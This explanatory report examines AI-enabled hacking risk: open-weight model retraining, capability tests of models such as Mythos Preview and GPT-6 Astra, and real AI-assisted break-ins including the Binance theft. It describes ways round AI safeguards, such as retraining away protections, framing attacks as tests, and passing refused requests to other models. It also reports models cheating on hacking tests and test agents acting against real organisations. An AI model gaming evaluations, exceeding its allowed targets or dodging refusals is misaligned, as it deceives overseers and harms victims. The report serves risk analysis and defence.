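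These delays don't show that AI is already making things worse. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and CPO Magazine (2026) attributes the slower patching to organisations struggling with a 50% increase in critical vulnerabilities. Attackers had also become very fast before the 2026 models arrived. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time to exploitation, which fell from 63 days after the patch in 2018 to an estimated 7 days before it in 2025. It is hard to see how AI could shorten that time much further.

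The average time to exploitation covers only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. It leaves out the thousands they ignored, many of which AI could bring into use. AI may mainly affect how many flaws attackers exploit, rather than how soon they exploit them.

### Models that nobody can recall

Altman's worry about open-weight models concerned biology, but it applies to hacking too. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), retraining on fewer than 100 examples can undo the protections developers have tried to build into such models. The maker of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, but a corrected open-weight model helps only if people adopt it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Malicious users have no reason to adopt it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight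 models are four to seven months behind comparable closed ones, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), so defenders have about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears.

The Safety Report describes removing harmful topics from the training data as more promising. That may work for biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is specialised, but it looks much harder for hacking. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which developers want for ordinary programming.

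Critics of restrictions reply that closed models are vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used retraining to strip safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt. Mother Jones reported in October 2026 that hackers had gotten closed models to help them by presenting an attack as a harmless test. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that defenders also need open-weight models, because they can't safely depend on a few companies for access and pricing.

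These are reasons to doubt that restricting open-weight models would solve the problem, but they don't make a large attack less likely, since attackers who can misuse closed models don't need to wait for open ones. Open weights are still a special case because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses, nobody can recall them after a mistake.

### Who would do it

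Lohn sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. Few attackers have had both the ability and the wish to do great damage. States have the ability, but a country might respond to a cyberattack on its infrastructure by bombing the attacker. Criminals usually want money, and the governments that shelter them press them not to provoke other countries. Terrorists want disruption or destruction but have mostly lacked the skill, and AI could give them some of it.

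The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya show that fear of retaliation does not always deter attackers. They also suggest that a worldwide disaster can happen without anyone wanting one. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, and NotPetya's intended target was Ukraine. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause fuel shortages. Murphy and Stone conclude that attackers can't judge the damage in advance, and that restraint will become harder to maintain as the number of attackers grows. The argument therefore only has to assume that some attackers will risk vast damage, not that they want to cause it.

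AI's effect on deterrence is unclear. Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide the habits and reused tools that help investigators recognise an attacker. Lohn thinks many other clues would remain, such as motives and intercepted messages, and that AI may help investigators put them together. He also suggests that smarter malware could target victims more precisely. A state with such malware might have kept something like NotPetya inside Ukraine.

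### How attempts add up

AI could raise the risk by increasing the number of attempts, even if no single attack became more dangerous. Suppose each serious attempt has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts in a year | Chance of catastrophe per attempt | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
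|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |

Ten times as many attempts turn a small risk into a large one, but defenders can cancel the increase by making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. Lohn makes the same point without numbers and adds that attackers who try more often also reveal themselves more often, which helps defenders trace them and disrupt their operations.

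The result depends heavily on who makes the extra attempts. If the additional 4,500 come from beginners, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the total chance rises only from 4.9% to 5.3%. To reach 39%, AI would have to multiply what skilled groups can do or raise others to their level. The forum evidence about novices therefore matters less than what AI does for people who are already competent.

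### When many systems share one component

Real attempts are not independent, because computers around the world run the same software. A single Windows exploit helped both 2017 worms spread, and the flaws revealed in October 2026 were in PHP, a programming language many websites depend on. Such a flaw makes thousands of attempts easier at once, and they all become harder as owners install the patch.

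The result of the invented example changes greatly if the attempts depend on a shared flaw. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 no attempt can cause a catastrophe, but in the remaining year a widely used component has an open flaw that gives each attempt a 1 in 100 chance. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000. But with 5,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 39% to about 1%, and with 500 attempts the chance is also about 1%. In the year with the flaw, though, about 50 of the 5,000 attempts succeed.

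Reality is somewhere between the two versions. The closer it is to the second, the less the chance of a very large attack depends on the number of attempts, and the more it depends on how often a serious flaw appears in a shared component and who finds it first.

Attackers have good reason to look for flaws that many institutions share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a provider becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it, and states and others that want to cause disruption are the first to find it worth attacking. If that is right, past attacks, which were mostly smaller crimes, are a poor guide to how bad the worst attack could be. AI could also create new shared weaknesses. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), when similar models write, defend and test software,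 a flaw that one model misses is likely to be missed by the others.

Weakening the connections between systems should limit the damage from an attack, but increasing the capacity for repairs may limit it more. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) simulated break-ins spreading through 260 connected systems, including heavily connected hubs, with AI finding vulnerabilities eight times faster. His risk measure ended at 0.83 when he weakened the connections by 60%, at 0.66 when he doubled the capacity for repairs, and at 0.62 when he did both. In his abstract, Faghani claims a greater benefit from weaker connections than these results support. The inputs are assumptions, so the figures are useful only for comparing the remedies within his model.

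### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can search their own code before an attacker does, and a program that doesn't change contains a limited number of flaws. In a 2019 analysis summarised by Murphy and Stone, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, again an invented number, shows why. Suppose both sides search independently and equally well, and attackers can use any flaw they find that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers find 100, the defender has fixed 10 of those, and 90 remain usable. If each finds 50%, attackers are left with 250. If each finds 99%, they are left with about 10. As both sides get better at searching, the number of flaws attackers can use rises at first, then falls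 to almost none.

Chauvin believes AI is pushing software towards the far end of that scale. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together have found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities, counting only those in code people have examined with them. He also thinks attackers and defenders who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer flaws than in the example.

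New code also brings new flaws, so in Faghani's model the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls only while people find or remove them faster than programmers introduce them. The backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows when people find flaws faster than an organisation can fix them, so an organisation that only buys a better search tool may end up with a larger backlog.

Mosk provides the best evidence so far on what happens in practice. He studied 13 large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for defensive work. He compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these organisations' disclosed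 vulnerabilities within a month. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

Mosk found no change in the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploited, so most of the fall in the share exploited must come from the larger number disclosed. His results are good evidence that disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it hurt them. He could not observe whether customers installed the patches, and the organisations he studied are among the best equipped in the world. Outside researchers who had specialised in these organisations' code moved on to other companies' software and reported more flaws there, which benefited those companies.

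Even if AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the number of successful attacks can rise, and the damage with it. In an illustrative example in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI makes both attack and defence four times faster, and successful exploits also rise fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only the attackers use AI, the figure is 13.23.

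Several writers expect defenders to gain in the end, but only after a bad period. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think defence will probably benefit eventually, especially where updates are easy, as on phones and browsers. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and say there may be "a few years of constant hacks". Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027, because each patch for an old flaw exposes everyone who is slow to install it. Nobody knows how long this period will last, but on both accounts it includes the year that Allen asked Altman about.

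Chauvin expects the threat from AI agents that break into company networks step by step to last longer. These agents can try passwords, deceive employees and exploit careless settings as well as software flaws, so better code removes only some of their options. The criminals who broke into Change Healthcare, for example, used stolen credentials, and no patch would have stopped them.

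## Tests of how well AI models can hack

AI companies test how far their own AI agents can get in breaking into a system without human help. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside security firms run separate tests. Most of these tests use puzzles, simulated company networks, or searches for unknown flaws in real software.

### How the tests work

Security specialists call the puzzles capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluator builds a small system with a weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. A model succeeds by producing the flag. Each puzzle tests one skill, such as breaking an encryption scheme or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, from ones suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to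 ones that require ten or more years of experience.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can combine such skills over a long operation. AISI built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI counts how many steps it completes and how many attempts reach the end. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial machinery.

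Tests on real software use current programs or devices in which nobody has planted a weakness. The evaluator gives the model a goal, such as running its own code on the target, and the model succeeds if it finds a way in and its exploit works. AI companies run many of these tests themselves. The security firm Irregular has a set of 226 such challenges, called FrontierCyber, which uses off-the-shelf software and hardware.

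An easier version gives the model a known vulnerability and asks it only to write the exploit. This measures half of an attacker's job, but it is much easier to score because the evaluator knows the flaw exists and can give every model the same one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day after Axios published the Altman interview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In Anthropic's tests, summarised in *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also graded results on a five-level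 scale of severity. Mythos Preview reached the highest grade by taking control of ten fully patched programs, while the best result from earlier models was a single crash at the third grade.

The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Natural 20's *Anthropic says its new AI model is too dangerous to release* reports that expert contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. It also says that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. That anecdote is directly relevant to the shortage of skilled attackers, although these engineers were not ordinary beginners.

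Older tests had become too easy to measure the abilities of such a model. Mythos Preview solved all 40 puzzles in the public Cybench set. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the model's results on two harder tests that academic researchers had just built with outside partners.

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It awards points for 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so in the same set-up, though one did so twice with proprietary tools. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, wrote that Mythos Preview "cleanly and flawlessly" executed one of its exploit plans that he and another expert had dismissed as too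 complex.

ExploitGym covers 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux operating system and many other programs. Given two hours for each, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%), compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. The test's creators told Epoch AI, the research group behind *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that perhaps 60% to 70% do, which would mean the model succeeded on 25% to 29% of those. The evaluators had switched off some standard protections, so an attacker would have found many of these targets harder.

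Epoch AI combined the scores from about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI saw much weaker evidence of a leap in the ability to find them. In May, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

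The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-examined one, but this result and the other evidence suggest that the big change in April was in turning flaws into working exploits. Attackers can learn about flaws from published patches, so a model doesn't need to find new ones to be dangerous.

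### The British tests and the pace of progress

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so this result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

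A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best in seven of ten attempts.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Failures on a test network only use up computing time, but on a real network the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out.

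Success also depends on how many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, a model can use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, which even a small criminal group could afford.

To measure progress over time, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in 80% of attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, either measured directly or estimated by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 16 minutes. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task in its trend estimates, to keep old and new models comparable.

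Lyptus Research made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It used the same method that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses for general software work.

| Estimate | Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
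| AISI, hacking | As estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the small budget. There were only six such tasks, the longest took 12 hours, and AISI had timed few humans on them.

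The general pace is better established than any single figure. When AISI left out one earlier model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would more than triple between Altman's April interview and the end of 2026, so attackers might have much better tools by the end of the year he was warning about.

### Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

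OpenAI's models also improved on the company's own hacking puzzles, from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

A model counts as Critical if it meets either of the framework's two conditions. A model that can build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help therefore qualifies, even if it cannot plan a new kind of attack. Hardened systems have extra layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough to take them over.

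On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

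Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to get full marks. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

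OpenAI then told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system, both hardened. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn a limited user's access to the operating system into full control. An attacker using this method would first need some other way onto the machine.

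Irregular tested Astra too, in work with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results on its challenges with real software and hardware:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The flaws Astra found included one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. It also exploited a browser flaw, but with one of the browser's main protections turned off. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

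That seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion, but the tests used different targets, and OpenAI gave Astra a great deal of time and help from other agents. The two evaluators may also mean different things by "hardened" and "fully hardened". The public evidence shows convincingly that Astra can break into some of the best-protected software in everyday use, but there is weaker evidence that it can do this in *many* critical systems, as the definition requires.

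OpenAI assigned the rating itself. A Critical rating makes the model look powerful, but it also committed the company to expensive safeguards and to delays, so it is hard to say whether self-interest favored a higher or a lower rating. AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no general hacking scores for Astra that could show whether the rating was right.

The rating meant that OpenAI needed strong safeguards even for Astra's use inside the company, but it did not mean that every customer could use the model's full abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI measured Astra's published scores with access meant for approved defenders.

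OpenAI wanted its safeguards to prevent an exploit for widely used software that could spread like a worm, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions. WannaCry and NotPetya were attacks of the first kind. Within five months of Altman's interview, OpenAI was planning for the possibility that its own product could help someone carry out another attack of that kind.

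Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but well behind the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, the company wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 that they were its strongest models for hacking so far, at or above the level of Mythos 5.

One of Irregular's tests, a set of ten long attack scenarios with several stages each, allows a rough comparison between the companies. The average success rate was 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI collected these two figures, and Irregular confirmed that they were comparable between laboratories. Irregular later measured 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. If the test stayed the same, the best result about doubled between April and September.

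### How far open-weight models trail

These top models are all closed, and Altman was more worried about open-weight ones. Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model trails by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It did about as well on 70 puzzles as Opus 4.6, released in February, but on The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI trusts the puzzle results more because it has few simulated networks.

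Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. It would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a puzzle, but AISI got around this by asking again.

The lag of seven months or less did not depend on either of those models matching Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its figure does not predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Simply adding four to seven months to April would give August to November 2026.

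The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, slightly further than Opus 4.6. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

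The gap was much wider in building exploits. Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, while the leading models did so with an average of 20. Three months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could sometimes take over a small, badly protected network if someone gave it a way in, but it could not write the kind of exploit that made the 2017 worms so destructive. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

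Stating the lag as a single number of months hides this difference. Hospitals and small firms with poor security have less time to prepare than the lag for the best exploits suggests, while a new worm built with an open-weight model may be further away than the puzzle scores indicate. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

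### What the tests leave out

The simulated networks were easier to attack than most well-run real ones. AISI noted that they had no security staff to stop the intruder, lacked common defensive tools, and imposed no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model started inside the network, and the designers had made sure there was a path to full control. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

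That conclusion still matters because many organisations are weakly defended, and a large attack on them would not require a model that can beat the best security teams. But an attacker would have to get into each network first, and disrupting hospitals in several countries would be much harder than controlling 20 simulated computers. The tests do not measure how many victims an attacker could reach before defenders reacted, how quickly services would recover, or how much money victims would lose.

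Scores may also come from versions of a model that most people cannot buy. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on American models to measure the models' full abilities rather than their refusals. This is the right way to find out what would happen if someone stole a model or got past its safeguards, but the results greatly overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

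Some errors make models look better at hacking than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended vulnerability for only 157 of them. The other 69 are still relevant, since an attacker would accept any way in, but they did not show that the model could exploit the intended vulnerability.

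Other choices in test design make models look less capable than they are. AISI says its tests understate what recent models can do because they use a small token budget and simple tools. A well-funded attacker would spend more and probably combine the model with human experts, whom most of these tests exclude. Because the tests can overstate or understate a model's ability, their scores are better for comparing models than for estimating the chance of a successful attack.

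The British government article *When AI leaves the lab* also says that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. AISI responded by planning ranges with active monitoring, protective software on each computer and staff who respond to intrusions as they happen. Building realistic ranges is also dangerous. In one exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

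Irregular's smaller challenges give some hint of how defences might affect an AI's attacks. Astra succeeded every time in the simulated network attacks and exploit tasks, a large improvement on Sol, but only 52% of the time in tasks that tested evasion, compared with 51% for Sol.

In the closest thing to a test with live defences, AISI's engineers had several leading models search a copy of its research platform for weaknesses. The copy had the same detection systems and defences as the real platform. AISI reported that every model found problems worth fixing. That is useful to defenders, but finding a weakness is easier than using it to cross a defended network before anyone can respond.

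## Real break-ins that involved AI

Attackers were using AI in real break-ins before Axios published the Altman interview, and by the autumn of 2026 they were using it against hundreds of organisations at a time. The most costly attack of the period was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but AI's role is harder to establish there than in any of the other attacks. In other cases, AI agents under test broke into real companies that nobody had told them to attack.

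### Attacks before the warning

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic said the attackers got into only a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not name the victims or say how much they lost, so outsiders could not check its estimate.

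A Spanish-speaking group broke into six Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and January 2026, according to SecuriTricks' *Vibe Hacking* (2026), a summary of research by the security company Trend Micro. The group opened hidden connections into the victims' networks, and AI agents ran commands through them. *Vibe Hacking* reports that Trend Micro counted this campaign and another, which began in April 2026 against Brazilian financial institutions, among the first it had seen in which AI agents carried out an attack from the first entry to the removal of data.

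Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* probably concerns the same break-ins in Mexico. Gambit Security, which discovered them, said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records. No public service is known to have stopped because of the leak.

The third case before the interview reached many more networks. In February 2026 Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Firewalls control the traffic entering a company's network. The attacker used AI to help plan the campaign and write tools that tried weak passwords on firewalls that could be reached from the internet and required only a password, and did not exploit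 any vulnerability in the devices. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. Amazon thought some of the break-ins might have been preparation for ransomware, but it gave no figure for losses.

The FortiGate campaign fits Murphy and Stone's argument that badly defended organisations have been safe mainly because few people had time to attack them. The campaign needed neither a new exploit nor an especially skilled attacker.

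### Banks, governments and a faster pace

In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic described operations in which people still chose the targets. AI agents did more of the work, from gathering information to collecting passwords, so each operator could attack more victims at once. Sharma's *From chatbots to hackers* (2026) reports that one operation targeted more than 20 organisations, including government, defence and diplomatic bodies.

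On 21 October the security start-up Straiker published a report on CyberCartel, a criminal group that had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The group has been active since at least 2012 and used to work mostly by hand or with fixed scripts, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* (2026). It built its new system, CARLIY0S, on an open-source program for automated security testing.

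The system divided the work among models from several companies. SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that SpaceX's Grok searched the web for information about the targets, four agents running on Claude worked out how to attack them, and another Claude model directed the operation. When Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Moonshot AI's Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code the group had prepared, so a refusal could slow the attack without stopping it.

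It is much less clear what CyberCartel gained. Straiker found a database with 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). That is about 11 records per target, although the database may hold only part of what the group took. DonanımHaber also mentions six back doors (hidden ways into a system) and more than 200 vulnerabilities in the targets' systems, some previously undocumented. The agents got into some customers' bank accounts with little human help, but Straiker did not name the banks or say how many break-ins succeeded or how much money was taken. The Information, the news outlet that reported the findings, examined stolen records from one institution.

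Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* points out that 400 is the number of targets, and that the group did not necessarily get into all of them. But the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* goes on to say that the group stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions.

In South Korea, attackers used AI agents against 16 banks and investment companies, Hindustan Times reported. The attacks began in late September, and Juno News' *AI cyberattacks target banks worldwide* says reports linked some of them to ARTEX, an AI-powered hacking tool. Customer information leaked from several institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. At Shinhan, the leak exposed the personal credit information of at least 25,000 customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody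 has publicly established how the work was split between ARTEX and its operators.

A China-linked group used AI tools against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October, according to Juno News. Its targets included government departments, telecommunications companies, banks and defence organisations. Researchers confirmed that it had gained access to at least nine of them. At about the same time, Microsoft warned that a Chinese group called Storm-0940 was using AI to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations through the service ConnectWise, Hindustan Times reported. The two reports may describe the same campaign.

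These attacks overlapped with the disclosure of the PHP flaws, and some security experts spoke of a "Black October". On 21 October Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the moment to early March 2020, just before the pandemic closed much of the world. He wrote, "Internet lockdowns in a couple of months?" No general internet shutdown had happened by early December.

### The Binance theft

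On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The previous record was $1.5 billion, stolen from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. As of early December, the Binance theft was still the costliest publicly known attack of the year.

TRM Labs and Chainalysis, two firms that trace cryptocurrency payments, attributed the theft within a day to a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI did the same on 31 October. North Korea denied the accusation, which Kim Jong Un's sister called a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North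 Korea."

The FBI and the two firms probably relied partly on the same public record of payments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. It is still much stronger than a denial from the accused government. But IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI did not establish how the attackers got in. The account of the break-in comes from Binance, which published it on 3 November and called its findings preliminary.

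According to the extracts in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the preparation began in June. An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency, was looking for an AI coding tool. He ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for adding software to a Mac. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

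In September they approached a different engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a real recruitment site. Someone posing as a project director arranged interviews for him with a fake HR representative and the chief executive of a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded a programming test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

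In Binance's account of the break-in, AI first appears on 20 October, when the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the man they had tricked in June, and on it they found a digital pass for starting new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script that reached Binance's signing service, the system that authorises transfers from its wallets. Binance's own system approved the transfers, so the attackers didn't have to steal the secret keys to the wallets.

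The attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance soon suspended withdrawals, but that did not stop every transfer. Its staff had to work out new procedures to cancel the permissions the attackers had given themselves, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

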